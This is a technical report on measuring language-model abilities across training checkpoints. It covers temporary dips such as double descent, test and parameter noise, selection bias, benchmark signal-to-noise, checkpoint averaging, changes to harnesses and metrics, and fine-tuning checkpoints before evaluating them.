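A network can get worse and then recover within a single training run. In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues trained image classifiers on data that they had deliberately mislabeled in part. In large enough networks, the error on new images fell, rose, and then fell again as training continued. They called this epoch-wise double descent.

The rise in error came at about the time the network became able to fit nearly all its training images, including those with wrong labels. One possible explanation is that the network first learns what most cats look like, then has to learn that one particular cat is labelled "dog", which disrupts its answers for similar cats. With more training, a large network can treat the mislabelled cat as an isolated exception and recover its accuracy on the others. This is the reverse of overregularisation,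 in which a newly learned rule temporarily disrupts exceptions learned earlier.

Whether a network recovered depended on its size. Medium-sized networks, which could only just fit the training data, got worse and didn't improve again, so it was best to stop training them early. Networks too small to fit the data kept improving. Reinhard Heckel and Fatih Yilmaz (2020) also suggested that the pattern arises because different parts of a network learn at different speeds and the overall error curve combines several simpler ones. By changing the learning rates of individual layers, they could remove the second descent, so that the network reached a low error without the temporary rise.

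One experiment suggests that a small language model also makes a burst of mistakes just before it learns to form words reliably. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters on Shakespeare, one character at a time. At each checkpoint, they had it generate 30,000 characters and counted a word as wrong if it didn't occur in the training text.

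The number of different wrong words stayed level for about 200 steps, peaked near step 250 and then fell sharply. The number of different correct words, which had been growing slowly, rose quickly between steps 250 and 400. The average correct word lengthened from about 1.5 characters to 2.5. For example, the model at first produced mostly "y", then briefly "yo", and then "you" became common while the fragments declined. The change was not visible in the loss curve, but it occurred with all five random seeds.

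Hong and Hong counted how many different wrong words the model wrote, so the peak is easy to misread as a fall in accuracy. A model that writes 20 different non-words once each has a higher count than one that writes "th" a hundred times, even though it makes far fewer mistakes in total. At step 150, wrong words already outnumbered correct ones among the most frequent outputs, and by step 250 short correct words such as "to" and "is" were becoming common. The variety of errors rose before the model settled on real words, but the experiment doesn't show that the model lost any ability.

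Two earlier dips are clearer cases. Evanson and colleagues' GPT-2 copies got worse for a time at singular verbs, and the 160-million-parameter Pythia got worse for a time at identifying who did what in a sentence. Pythia's score fell below chance, which suggests that it had picked up a misleading pattern, as with Hindsight Neglect.

### Finding the cause of a dip

A score that falls and returns could have at least three causes. The model may be reorganising, as when a new rule temporarily overrides known exceptions. It may have forgotten something and learned it again. Or the training data may have changed. Random variation can also produce a dip, so the evaluator should first confirm that the fall is real. After that, three kinds of evidence help to tell the causes apart:

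| Cause | Errors at the bottom | Items that get worse | Same training with the data reordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorganisation | Most follow one pattern, which also gives right answers on new items | Exceptions to that pattern | Dip comes at a similar stage of learning |
| Forgetting and relearning | Mixed, or similar to errors from before the model learned the skill | Items the model hasn't practised recently | Dip shrinks if practice is spread evenly |
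| Change in data | Answers lean towards whatever the new data has most of | Items unlike the new data | Dip moves with the change, or disappears if the data is mixed from the start |

Error types are the easiest evidence to collect, because the evaluator only has to read existing outputs. Suppose a model's score on 100 irregular verbs falls from 90 to 60. If 36 of its 40 errors are forms like "goed" and "comed", the model is probably applying the -ed rule too widely. If the errors are blanks, unrelated words and unchanged verbs, forgetting is more likely. Testing the model on invented verbs gives stronger evidence, because a model that has learned the rule should now get more of them right than it did before the dip.

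An average score can hide a drop that shows up in the results for individual items. On a test with 50 irregular verbs and 50 invented ones, a model might get 45 of the irregular verbs and 10 of the invented ones right before the dip, then 25 and 45 at the bottom of it. Its accuracy on irregular verbs would fall from 90% to 50%, while its total would rise from 55 to 70. The evaluator should group the items by a property that doesn't depend on the scores, such as whether a verb is regular, to avoid the problem of lucky answers in Wu and Lo's easy group.

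Neither kind of evidence shows what set off the change, because a dip can be both a reorganisation inside the model and the result of a change in its data. The 1986 network would have passed both tests for reorganisation, since it wrongly applied the "-ed" rule to irregular verbs while it kept improving on regular ones. Yet the dip began when Rumelhart and McClelland added 410 verbs to the training data. To find out whether the order of the data was responsible, they could have trained the network again on all 420 verbs from the first pass. If the early success and later dip both disappeared, the order would be the cause.

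Repeating the whole training run of a large language model would usually cost too much. A developer who has kept the checkpoint from just before the dip can instead train several copies from it on the remaining data, each in a different order but with the same learning rate at each step. If every copy dips at about the same point, the order of the data after the checkpoint is probably not the cause. If the timing varies, the developer can check whether the same batch of data comes before each fall. Because the copies share the same earlier training, this test can't rule out a cause from before the checkpoint.

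The training schedule can narrow down the possible causes of a dip before anyone runs an experiment. Olmo 3's developers changed the data twice during base training, so if a dip started at one of those points, the data would be the first cause to check. Dips in Pythia are harder to interpret because its developers gave every model size the same data in the same order. If several sizes dipped at the same step, the cause could be a normal stage of learning or an unusual stretch of text. Hong and Hong trained models with five seeds, so the burst of errors they found is unlikely to be an accident of one run. But all five models learned from the same text, so we can't tell from them whether a different text would produce the same burst.

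### Decisions made at the bottom

A developer who sees test error rising may stop training too soon. Suppose the error at six successive checkpoints would be 30%, 20%, 25%, 28%, 22% and 15%. A common rule is to stop training after two rises in a row and keep the best checkpoint so far. A developer following it would release the second checkpoint, with an error of 20%, and never reach the one with 15%. But the same rule would have been right for Nakkiran's medium-sized networks, whose error did not come down again. The developer can't tell the two cases apart from the first four scores alone.

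The mistake is more serious if the ability is dangerous. An evaluator who tests a model when the ability is at its lowest may report that the model can't do the task, and the developer may then relax its precautions just before further training brings the ability back. Similarly, someone who had seen only the medium-sized models fail at Hindsight Neglect might have expected larger ones to do even worse. If a model scores below chance on a dangerous task, its answers still carry information, and on a two-option test a user who noticed could reverse them and do better than guessing.

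People can also wrongly credit a remedy for a recovery. Parents rarely correct "goed", and children often ignore them when they do. In one recorded exchange, an adult repeatedly offers "held" and the child keeps saying "holded". Children learn the right forms anyway. If a developer responds to a similar dip by adding training data, the score may rise because of that data, or it may have been about to rise anyway. The developer can find out by training a second copy of the model from the same checkpoint without the extra data.

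## Telling a change in the model from a change in the measurement

A model that can answer 60% of a certain kind of question will not score exactly 60% on every test. If an evaluator draws 200 questions at random from a large pool, the score depends partly on which questions come up. The typical size of this error is the standard error:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the model's true success rate and n is the number of questions. With p = 0.6 and n = 200, the standard error is about 3.5 points, and about 95% of such tests would give a score between 53% and 67%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions, so reducing it to one point would take 2,400.

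A comparison between two scores is less certain than a single score, because both scores contain errors. If each of two checkpoints is tested on a different set of 200 questions, the standard error of the difference is about 4.9 points, so a fall from 60% to 54% would be weak evidence that the model had got worse.

### The best of many checkpoints

Suppose a developer tests ten equally good checkpoints and keeps the one with the highest score. If the errors are independent, that score will on average be 1.54 standard errors too high, which here is about 5 points. The developer would report about 65% for a model whose true rate is 60%, even though nobody made a mistake in any of the ten tests. The bias grows with the number of checkpoints:

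| Checkpoints tested | 2 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average excess of the highest score (points) | 2.0 | 4.0 | 5.3 | 7.8 | 8.7 |

The same figures apply in reverse to the lowest score, so someone who searches 50 checkpoints of a perfectly stable model for a dip will typically find one about 8 points deep.

The checkpoints are usually scored on the same test, so they share some of their error. If the questions happen to be easy, every score goes up together, which doesn't help one checkpoint beat another. If this shared error makes up three quarters of the variance, picking the best of ten adds about 2.7 points.

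*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Gong, Liggett and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team working on Microsoft's coding assistant chose checkpoints of a model that suggests edits while a programmer types. Their first test had 19 cases, most of them based on earlier failures, and another AI model marked each answer as a pass or a fail. They tested a checkpoint every 100 training steps, then tested more often around the promising ones, for example every 10 steps. In the two reinforcement learning runs that produced the released models, scores ranged from 14 to 19 out of 19. Both released checkpoints had the highest score in their run.

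Luck could produce much of that range. If every checkpoint had an 87% chance of passing each case, a single checkpoint would get a perfect score only 7% of the time, but there would be a 77% chance that at least one of 20 independent checkpoints did. But each run had an unbroken stretch of checkpoints that scored 18 or more, which suggests that some of the variation was real. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because checkpoints 10 steps apart are nearly the same model.

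Results on individual cases can be more informative than the total score. The earlier released model passed one case, but every checkpoint of the later model that the team evaluated failed it by duplicating code. Such a consistent failure is good evidence that the model changed, even though it lowers the total by only one point.

Gong and colleagues acknowledge that the scores they used for selection are not independent evidence of quality. They followed up with larger tests and randomised trials on users, but the trials were another round of selection. They completed trials of 20 candidates and reported 12 measures for each. If no candidate had differed from the existing system, about 12 of those 240 comparisons would still have passed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. One of the main results, a 10% fall in the number of suggestions that users dismissed, had a p-value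 of 0.045. They note that this is not significant after correcting for the 12 measures, which would require a p-value below about 0.004.

Choosing the best checkpoint can also lead to a mistaken theory about training. In *Navigating Simply, Aligning Deeply*, Pham, Dao and colleagues (2026) trained networks to find a target in a virtual world and measured how well the networks' internal activity predicted recordings from the brains of mice doing the same task. They conclude that performance peaks at around 200,000 training steps. But the model trained longest, for about 1.14 million steps, scored highest, at 0.1517. Two models trained for almost exactly 200,000 steps scored 0.1507 and 0.1470. That difference is about three quarters of the range across all nine models with that architecture, so the scores don't support any particular curve of performance over training.

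### Testing on the same questions

An evaluator who gives two checkpoints the same test can compare their answers question by question. The difference between their scores depends only on the questions that one checkpoint gets right and the other gets wrong.

Suppose a checkpoint gets 120 of 200 questions right and a later one gets 130. The same 5-point gain could come about in very different ways:

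| | Few answers change | Many answers change |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then right | 14 | 45 |
| Right, then wrong | 4 | 35 |
| Standard error of the difference (points) | 2.1 | 4.5 |
| Chance of so uneven a split if neither checkpoint is better | 3% | 31% |

In the first case, the later checkpoint is probably better on these questions. In the second, the model changed 80 of its answers, so a net gain of 10 could easily be luck. An evaluator who kept only the two totals could not tell the cases apart.

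A fixed set of questions can still be unrepresentative. If the training data later includes some of them, scores will rise for that reason alone. A second set of questions that nobody uses to choose checkpoints is a useful check.

### Noise in the parameters and noise in the test

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *MaP*, distinguish two reasons why scores fluctuate during training. The first is test noise, which comes from the measurement. If the model generates its answers partly at random, for example, the same checkpoint can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. The second is parameter noise, which comes from training. Each step adjusts the model to one small batch of data, so a checkpoint may be slightly better or worse than those just before and after it.

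An evaluator can reduce test noise by testing the same checkpoint repeatedly and averaging the results. This doesn't reduce parameter noise, because the checkpoint really is better or worse than its neighbours and so doesn't represent that stage of training well. The evaluator has to test the neighbouring checkpoints to detect this.

Many evaluators avoid randomness by using greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. Repeated tests of one checkpoint then normally give identical answers, which can make the score look more precise than it is. Greedy scores can still jump between neighbouring checkpoints, because a tiny change in the parameters may alter one early token and therefore the rest of the answer.

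Which of the two kinds of noise is larger depends on the benchmark. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues found in *Signal and Noise* (2025) that BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, can have little statistical error but a lot of variation between checkpoints, which adding questions would not fix. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, scores for the last 30 checkpoints of models with 1 billion parameters spanned 1.7 points, so a one-point fall between two of those checkpoints would not need an explanation.

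Heineman and colleagues found that a developer can use the last few checkpoints of a single training run to find out which benchmarks have a lot of parameter noise. They trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters each, varying the initial parameters in ten and the order of the data in the other ten. The benchmarks that varied a lot between these runs were mostly the same ones that varied a lot between the last few checkpoints of a single run (R² of 0.82 and 0.86). Checkpoints don't replace repeated runs, because the correlation doesn't mean that the two kinds of variation are equally large, and a single run can go wrong in a way that its own checkpoints don't reveal.

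### Benchmarks that can show a difference

A noisy benchmark can still be useful if the differences it has to detect are large. Heineman and colleagues measure this with a signal-to-noise ratio:

ratio = (highest model score − lowest model score) / (standard deviation of one model's last few checkpoints)

The numerator and denominator are each divided by the relevant average score first, so that benchmarks with different units can be compared. The models in the numerator were trained with similar amounts of computing power but on different data.

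The ratio is meant to show whether small experiments can guide large ones. A developer who can't afford to train 25 large models on 25 datasets might train 25 small ones and choose the dataset that does best. Heineman and colleagues checked how often small models ranked a pair of datasets in the same order as models with 1 billion parameters. Benchmarks with a higher signal-to-noise ratio gave more reliable rankings (a correlation of 0.79), but neither signal nor noise alone predicted reliability well.

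Some popular tests do very badly by this standard. With exact-match scoring, the ratio was 1.9 for the Minerva MATH competition problems and 1.2 for the GSM8K school mathematics problems. Independent noise alone would spread 25 equally good models across about four standard deviations from best to worst, so ratios this low are no evidence of a real difference. Small models predicted the order of the larger ones 51% of the time on Minerva MATH and 46% on GSM8K, about as often as chance.

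Switching to a continuous metric helped a great deal. Bits per byte measures how improbable the model finds the correct answer:

bits per byte = −log₂(probability of the correct answer) / (length of the answer in bytes)

If a model gives a four-byte answer a probability of 1 in 16, the result is 1 bit per byte. If the probability rises to 1 in 4, the result improves to 0.5, although the model will probably still answer wrongly. With this metric, the signal-to-noise ratio on Minerva MATH rose from 1.9 to 88.6, and the order from the small models was correct 90% of the time. Rankings improved on 90% of the benchmarks.

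These small models could barely solve the problems, so bits per byte helps identify the more promising training data but doesn't show which model can do mathematics. Using bits per byte also made some forecasts worse. When Heineman and colleagues used small models to predict the score of a 13-billion-parameter model, it raised the error on *Jeopardy!* questions from 3.5% to 18.6%.

They also tried dropping the noisiest parts of a benchmark. Using only 16 subjects from MMLU gave rankings that were 2.6 points more reliable than those from the full test. They chose 16 after comparing many possible numbers of subjects, so some of this gain may come from picking the best of many results. Errors in the questions provide better evidence that the noisy parts are poor tests. An earlier project had found errors in at least 5% of the questions in each of 20 MMLU subjects, and 10 of those subjects were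 among the 20 with the lowest signal-to-noise ratio.

### Averaging checkpoints and sampling more answers

An evaluator can smooth a noisy curve by averaging the scores of neighbouring checkpoints. Heineman and colleagues found that this raised the reliability of rankings on the average of all 30 benchmarks from 68.9% to 71.3%.

MaP instead combines one technique for parameter noise with another for test noise. The first is to average the parameters of the last few checkpoints, number by number, and test the resulting model. Training continues from the latest ordinary checkpoint, so the averaging doesn't affect it. If the noise in five checkpoints were independent, averaging would cut its variance to a fifth. The second technique, for mathematics and programming, is to sample several answers and report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is correct. If the chance of success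 on one attempt is p, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Wang and colleagues judge the result by how steadily scores rise. They use Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of checkpoints. It is 1 if the later checkpoint always has the higher score, about 0 if the order is random, and −1 if the later one always has the lower score. These are the values before and after they applied both techniques, averaging five checkpoints and using pass@16:

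| Model | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0.82 → 0.95 | 0.83 → 0.89 | 0.13 → 0.49 | 0.76 → 0.86 |
| 4 billion | 0.80 → 0.87 | 0.66 → 0.62 | 0.27 → 0.75 | 0.82 → 0.88 |
| 8 billion | 0.86 → 0.93 | 0.79 → 0.90 | 0.38 → 0.63 | 0.58 → 0.78 |

The curves became steadier in 11 of the 12 cases, all except the 4-billion-parameter model on MATH. In four cases, including that one, one technique alone worked better than both together. For the smallest model on HumanEval, averaging alone gave 0.71, compared with 0.49 for the combination. Pass@16 alone made the 4-billion-parameter model's curve on GSM8K less steady, from 0.80 to 0.66.

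Averaging more checkpoints didn't always help either. In a separate comparison on HumanEval, tau rose from 0.45 to 0.79 with eight checkpoints but dropped to 0.39 with 12. On multiple-choice tests, pass@k lowered tau sharply. For CMMLU, a set of Chinese exam questions, tau was 0.91 with greedy answers and 0.30 with pass@4. A model that guesses at random among four options has a 68% chance of being right at least once in four attempts, so the score is a poor measure of what the model knows. Wang and colleagues recommend pass@k only for tasks where the model has to write out an answer.

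Their best evidence that averaging reveals something real comes from three models they trained separately on mathematics, code and general knowledge. The curves for single checkpoints crossed repeatedly, so it was hard to say which model was best at each subject. After averaging, each model was consistently the best on tests of its own subject, as expected.

### How smoothing can hide a real fall

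Kendall's tau is higher when scores rise steadily, whatever the reason. The two invented runs near the start of this report contain no noise. Run A, which scored 20, 40, 60, 70 and 70, has a tau of 0.8. Run B, which scored 20, 75, 35, 50 and 70, has a tau of only 0.4 because the model's ability really fell. An evaluator who chose a method by its tau would tend to prefer one that concealed that fall.

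Averaging can hide a temporary fall. In run B, the average scores for each set of three neighbouring checkpoints are 43, 53 and 52, so a 40-point fall becomes a dip of less than 2 points. Averaging parameters isn't the same as averaging scores, but it also mixes different stages of training. Wang and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 12.5 billion tokens in one experiment, so an average of eight combined models up to 87.5 billion tokens apart. An ability that appeared and disappeared within that window might not show up in the averaged model.

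Pass@16 can hide a fall even without averaging. If a model's success rate on a problem drops from 50% to 30%, pass@16 only falls from just under 100% to 99.7%. On hard problems, pass@16 magnifies changes, so a rise in the success rate from 1% to 2% takes it from 15% to 28%. This may explain some of the steadier curves, because an improvement that looks bigger is easier to see above the noise.

It is less clear whether pass@16 reduces the noise itself. Wang and colleagues give a formula in which it has a lower variance than a single answer, but the formula only works when far more than k answers (here, 16) are sampled. In the experiments where they report the number of samples, they drew 16 answers per problem, so each problem still produced only one yes-or-no result, which was whether any of the 16 was right. For a problem that the model solves 10% of the time, that result has a variance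 of 0.15, compared with 0.09 for a single answer.

A fairer test of a smoothing method would include a fall that researchers have already confirmed, such as the early dip in Evanson and colleagues' curves for singular verbs. A good method should remove the jitter from those curves and leave the dip.

### Repeating the whole run

Even perfect measurement of a single training run can't show whether a dip would happen again in another run. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained the five smallest Pythia models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, nine more times each. Including the originals, there are ten runs at each size, with 154 checkpoints per run. Each new random seed changed both the initial parameters and the order of the data.

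On tests where the models did better than chance, accuracy dropped between about step 10,000 and step 100,000 at every size except the largest, most clearly in the smallest models. Each run used a different data order, so an unusual stretch of text is very unlikely to be the cause, though it could have explained a dip in the original models. Van der Wal and colleagues point to earlier research on "saturation", which suggests that a small model's internal representations have too few dimensions to produce the full range of word predictions. They did not test this cause themselves.

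Final accuracy was generally similar from seed to seed, without the widespread split into high and low groups that Zhao and colleagues saw in small models trained on addition. But in two of the ten runs with 410 million parameters, the loss suddenly spiked and performance fell. A developer who trained only one such model could have ended up with one of these two. Repeating a run two or three times may not reveal the problem. If 20% of runs go wrong, there is about a 50% chance that three runs will all look normal.

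Signs of trouble appeared before the scores dropped. Van der Wal and colleagues used statistics such as the overall size of the parameters to sort checkpoints into five states. Normal runs passed through the states in order, while the two bad runs left the usual path early and later returned to a previous state. Reliably predicting a run's final performance took at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, so this was not yet a practical warning system.

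Runs with similar scores also gave different answers to many individual questions. From about step 10,000, agreement between runs of the same size was around 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On questions with four options, each chosen equally often, two runs with that level of agreement give the same answer only about 63% of the time. Evaluators who have tested only one run should therefore be careful about saying that models of that size can or can't answer a particular question.

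### Checkpoints from unfinished runs

A score can be accurate and repeatable but still give the wrong impression of how much the model has learned. As Qi and colleagues showed, a checkpoint from the middle of a long run lags behind a model that was trained in full on the same number of tokens. Their results also show that this lag can create an apparent fall. These are the pass@16 scores on the second-easiest level of MATH, after the same brief fine-tuning:

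| Training data seen | Model trained in full | Checkpoint from a 160-billion-token run |
|---|---|---|
| 20 billion tokens | 15.1% | 12.6% |
| 40 billion tokens | 14.9% | 8.7% |

The fully trained models score almost the same, so doubling the data made little difference on this test. Someone who looked only at the checkpoints would see the model lose nearly a third of its score. That fall is about 35 of the 894 problems, more than sampling error would usually produce. But Qi and colleagues compared only two checkpoints from one run, so parameter noise could explain some of it.

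They attribute the lag mainly to a learning rate that was still high. Averaging recent checkpoints has an effect similar to lowering the learning rate, according to Wang and colleagues, so it might reduce the lag as well as the noise. A more direct solution is to train a copy of the checkpoint briefly while lowering the learning rate, then test the copy. Either way, the evaluator is no longer testing the checkpoint itself and should say so.

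### Changes to the test

A curve can also move because someone has changed how the score is produced. In the Copilot project, the average reward, which is the score that reinforcement learning trains a model to increase, fell from 0.822 at the end of one stage to 0.602 at the start of the next. It fell because Gong and colleagues had changed the mix of tasks and started to require more complete suggestions, not because the model had suddenly got worse. By the end of the new stage the reward was still only 0.655, but the model's score for filling in missing blocks of code had risen from 75.9% to 82.3% on a test that checks answers by running them.

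Corrections to a method can have the same effect on comparisons between released models. METR, a research organisation, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR reported that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. A fix in March, described in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, then cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. At the reported rate, a 20% cut equals about a month of progress. If a chart mixed old and new values, a model with a time horizon 10% longer than its predecessor's could appear to have one 12% shorter.

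The software around a model can affect its score even more than how the score is calculated. A harness is the program that presents a task to the model, carries out its actions and manages what it can remember. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses memory-management features designed by OpenAI. Both scores are for the same model, so the 37-point difference is not a gain over time.

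The higher score is better evidence of what the model can do with suitable support, while the foundation treats the lower one as the fair comparison with other models. Mixing them would badly distort a trend. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, so the best score has risen by either 32 or 70 points since then, depending on which result is plotted.

When an evaluator has to change a test, the safest approach is to run old checkpoints or models on the new version. Running just one of them on both versions shows roughly how large the effect is, but the correction may not be the same for the rest. METR's fix did not reduce every value by the same percentage, and a harness designed for one company's model may not help another's much.

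### Charts of record scores

Many charts of AI progress show the highest score any model has achieved up to each date. Such a chart cannot fall, because a worse result never replaces a better one. If five successive models score 40, 55, 50, 48 and 60, the chart shows 40, 55, 55, 55 and 60. It therefore can't show whether newer models have lost abilities. For example, a chart of the Olmo family's highest scores on *Jeopardy!* questions would not show the newer model's lower score.

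Record charts, which plot the best score so far, also make noise look like progress. Suppose ten companies release equally good models, each with a true success rate of 60%, and test them on separate sets of 200 questions. On average, the record would climb from 60% after the first release to about 65% after the tenth. This best-of-many bias grows with each release because the record is the highest of a larger number of scores.

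### A measurement protocol

An evaluator who wants to follow an ability through training can avoid most of these errors by planning the measurements before the run starts:

1. Save checkpoints closely together early in training, when models change fastest, and regularly after that. The Pythia developers saved one at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then one every 1,000 steps. Add checkpoints just before and after any planned change in the data or learning rate. The evaluator need not test them all.

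2. Fix the questions, prompts, harness and grading method, and save every individual answer. Choose the number of questions according to the smallest change that would matter. If 15% of answers differ between two checkpoints, about 460 shared questions give an 80% chance of detecting a real 5-point change. With separate questions for each checkpoint, it would take about 1,500 per checkpoint at a success rate of around 60%.

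3. Measure the noise before interpreting the curve. Test one checkpoint several times to estimate test noise, and test a group of neighbouring checkpoints at a few points in the run to estimate parameter noise. Repeat the whole run with different seeds if possible. If the model is too big for that, repeated runs of a smaller model are a partial substitute, although the unstable runs in PolyPythias appeared only at the largest size.

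4. Use both exact match and a continuous metric. Record the share of answers in a valid format as well, which helps to separate lost ability from trouble with the instructions. For tasks with sampled answers, report the success rate on one attempt alongside pass@k.

5. Treat the highest peak and deepest dip as candidates until they pass a second test. Retest those checkpoints and their neighbours on questions that played no part in finding them. A real dip should still be there, though probably a little smaller.

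6. Publish the score of every tested checkpoint, with error bars and a note of any change to the model, data or test. If there is a smoothed line, show the original points behind it. State how many checkpoints the developer compared before choosing the final one.

Doing more of any one of these steps leaves less of the testing budget for the others. Sampling 16 answers to each of 200 problems at all 154 checkpoints of a Pythia run would take almost 500,000 answers for a single benchmark. An evaluator can use fewer answers by giving every third or fourth checkpoint a short test, then using the rest of the budget where the curve seems to change direction. The published curve should mark the points that got extra testing, because the evaluator chose them for looking unusual.

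## What a checkpoint can do after further training

A developer who plans to release a model only after post-training wants to know how good it will be then. The base model's score can be a poor guide to this, even if it is precise and repeatable. Testing more questions or averaging neighbouring checkpoints won't help, because the error doesn't come from noise.

A base model's score often understates what it can do after further training. Without post-training, a model may follow a mathematics question with more questions, or give an answer without working it out first. In *No Second Run*, researchers at the Shanghai Innovation Institute and Xinxu AI gave six base models the same light fine-tuning and tested them on MATH-500 before and after. Google's Gemma 4 26B went from 36.2% to 84.8%, and Alibaba's Qwen3 30B went from 76.6% to 96.4%, so the gap between them shrank from about 40 points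 to about 12. The fine-tuned models were also allowed to write longer answers, which probably helped.

The score can also be too high. A developer can raise it by adding exam-style questions and answers late in pre-training. If post-training would have taught the model the same thing anyway, the advantage later disappears.

To correct for both errors, an evaluator can give a copy of each checkpoint the same short fine-tuning before testing it, so that the remaining differences depend more on pre-training. Evaluators also use fine-tuning to recover abilities that safety training has suppressed, but base models normally haven't had safety training. Because the fine-tuning data can also teach new skills, a high score shows what the model can do with a little more training, not that it already had the ability.

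### Progress behind a flat score

The same researchers used this method while training their own model, 801-30B, on 11.8 trillion tokens. The model has about 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. The fine-tuning set had 6.33 billion tokens, about 0.05% of the pre-training total. Nearly all of it was mathematics, science and code in equal parts, with a small amount of instruction-following data.

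In two long stretches of the run, the average base score hardly moved while the average score after fine-tuning kept rising:

| Tokens seen | Base score | Score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 to 7 trillion | 60.96 → 60.76 | 65.34 → 66.83 |
| 8.1 to 11.5 trillion | 64.59 → 65.21 | 70.54 → 72.93 |

A developer who saw only the base scores might have stopped training at 4 trillion tokens, or changed a recipe that was still working.

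The team fine-tuned each checkpoint with only one random seed, and they warn against reading much into small differences between neighbouring checkpoints. The overall trend is harder to attribute to chance, because the fine-tuned score rose at six of seven successive checkpoints in the later stretch.

A bigger problem is that the base score is an average over 22 benchmarks and the fine-tuned score is an average over 13 different ones, so some of the divergence may come from the benchmarks rather than the fine-tuning. *ZGCM-1* tested 54 base checkpoints under fixed conditions, without fine-tuning any of them. By 2.5 trillion tokens, the model had made 92% of its total gain on MMLU. The last 1.7 trillion tokens added only 2.6 points there, but 7.1 points on the HumanEval programming problems. So even without fine-tuning, training on the same data can look nearly finished on one benchmark and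 productive on another. To isolate the effect of fine-tuning, the 801-30B team would have to run the same benchmarks before and after it.

They also compared how base and fine-tuned scores ranked 23 checkpoints. They gave the 13 earlier checkpoints two passes over the fine-tuning data, because these were weaker at following instructions, and gave the 10 later ones one pass. The rank correlation between the two scores, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, was 0.796 in the earlier group and 0.438 in the later one.

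Even 0.796 overstates how useful the base score was. The seven earliest checkpoints ranked as the bottom seven on both measures, which accounts for much of the agreement. Among the other six, which cover the first flat stretch, the published scores give a correlation of about −0.55, and the checkpoint with the lowest base score had the highest score after fine-tuning. Six checkpoints are too few to show that the relationship is really negative, but the base score clearly did not help in choosing between them.

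The first plateau ended soon after the team changed the training data at step 210,000. They cut the share of web text from 48% to 23% and added more papers, books, and questions and answers. By step 225,000 the base score had risen by 3.3 points. Some of that gain might have come from practice with the question format. But the fine-tuned score also rose, by 2.8 points, even though the later checkpoint had only one pass of fine-tuning instead of two. This suggests that the model had improved in ways that would last through post-training.

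### Learning aptitude

A single round of fine-tuning gives one point on a curve. With more data, a model that starts behind may overtake one that starts ahead. *No Second Run* calls the speed at which a model improves during fine-tuning its learning aptitude, and describes it with a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

s(N) = b + k × log₁₀(N/N₀)

Here s is the test score and N is the amount of fine-tuning data. N₀ is the amount the model has seen at the first test, b is the fitted score at that point, and k is the number of points gained each time the data increases tenfold. Rearranging the formula gives the data needed to reach a target score s*:

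N* = N₀ × 10^((s* − b)/k)

For example, suppose the target score is 60. A model with b = 40 and k = 10 has 20 points to gain at 10 points per tenfold increase, so it needs 100 times N₀. A model with b = 50 and k = 4 has only 10 points to gain, but it needs 10^2.5, or about 316, times N₀. The second model is ahead until both have been trained on about 46 times N₀, where the lines cross at a score of 56.7. Which model is better therefore depends on how much fine-tuning the developer can do.

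The team found a similar crossing on BFCL, a test of whether a model can call software functions correctly. At the first evaluation, after 55 steps of fine-tuning, 801-30B scored 31.3 and Qwen3 scored 40.0. But 801-30B gained 8.6 points per tenfold increase in data, compared with 3.3 for Qwen3, and it led at every evaluation they shared from step 697 onward. The final scores were 48.7 for 801-30B and 46.3 for Qwen3.

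The straight line is only a rough description. Lines drawn from the two models' first scores with these slopes cross only at about step 2,450, long after 801-30B took the lead. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, Qwen3 scored zero at each of the first three tests, up to step 120. A line can't represent that flat start, and its slope depends on how many of the zeros the evaluator includes. The formula must also fail near the top of the scale, since no score can exceed 100.

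A steep slope may reflect relevant practice during pre-training rather than a better general ability to learn. 801-30B's pre-training, for example, included 134 billion tokens of records of AI agents at work, mostly on software tasks. The team used the measure to compare different models, and suggests that others try it on checkpoints from a single run.

### The highest score from several protocols

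Another approach, which takes less compute, leaves the checkpoint unchanged and varies the test. An evaluator can show the model worked examples before the question, ask the question directly, or check which of several given answers the model assigns the highest probability, without having it generate one. Each procedure is called a protocol. The 801-30B team kept each checkpoint's highest score across protocols, reasoning that a model has an ability if it can solve the problem under any fair protocol.

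The upward bias from luck can be a few points. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the score of a model that solves half of them has a standard error of about 3.9 points. If three protocols work equally well and their errors are independent, the highest of the three scores will be 3.3 points too high on average. The real bias is probably smaller because the protocols share the same problems.

This bias can create a trend. Early in training, one protocol may work far better than the others, so the maximum is nearly always that protocol's score and there is little bias. If the other two later catch up, the maximum will tend to rise by a few points even though the best protocol hasn't improved. Protocols can also differ in their chance scores. A maximum that includes a four-option multiple-choice protocol will never be much below 25%, even if the model can't write out any right answers. An evaluator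 can remove the bias by using half the questions to choose the protocol and the other half to score the model, but this doesn't remove the difference in chance scores.

Comparisons between models are fair only if every model gets the same number of attempts. In its main comparison of base models, the team used the best score from several prompts and protocols only for Gemma 4, because that model was so sensitive to the prompt. Gemma 4 still came last, so the extra attempts did not change its rank.

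### Catastrophic overtraining

801-30B's base score stayed flat while its fine-tuned score rose. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found a more worrying pattern, in which the base model gets better but its fine-tuned version gets worse. They call this catastrophic overtraining.

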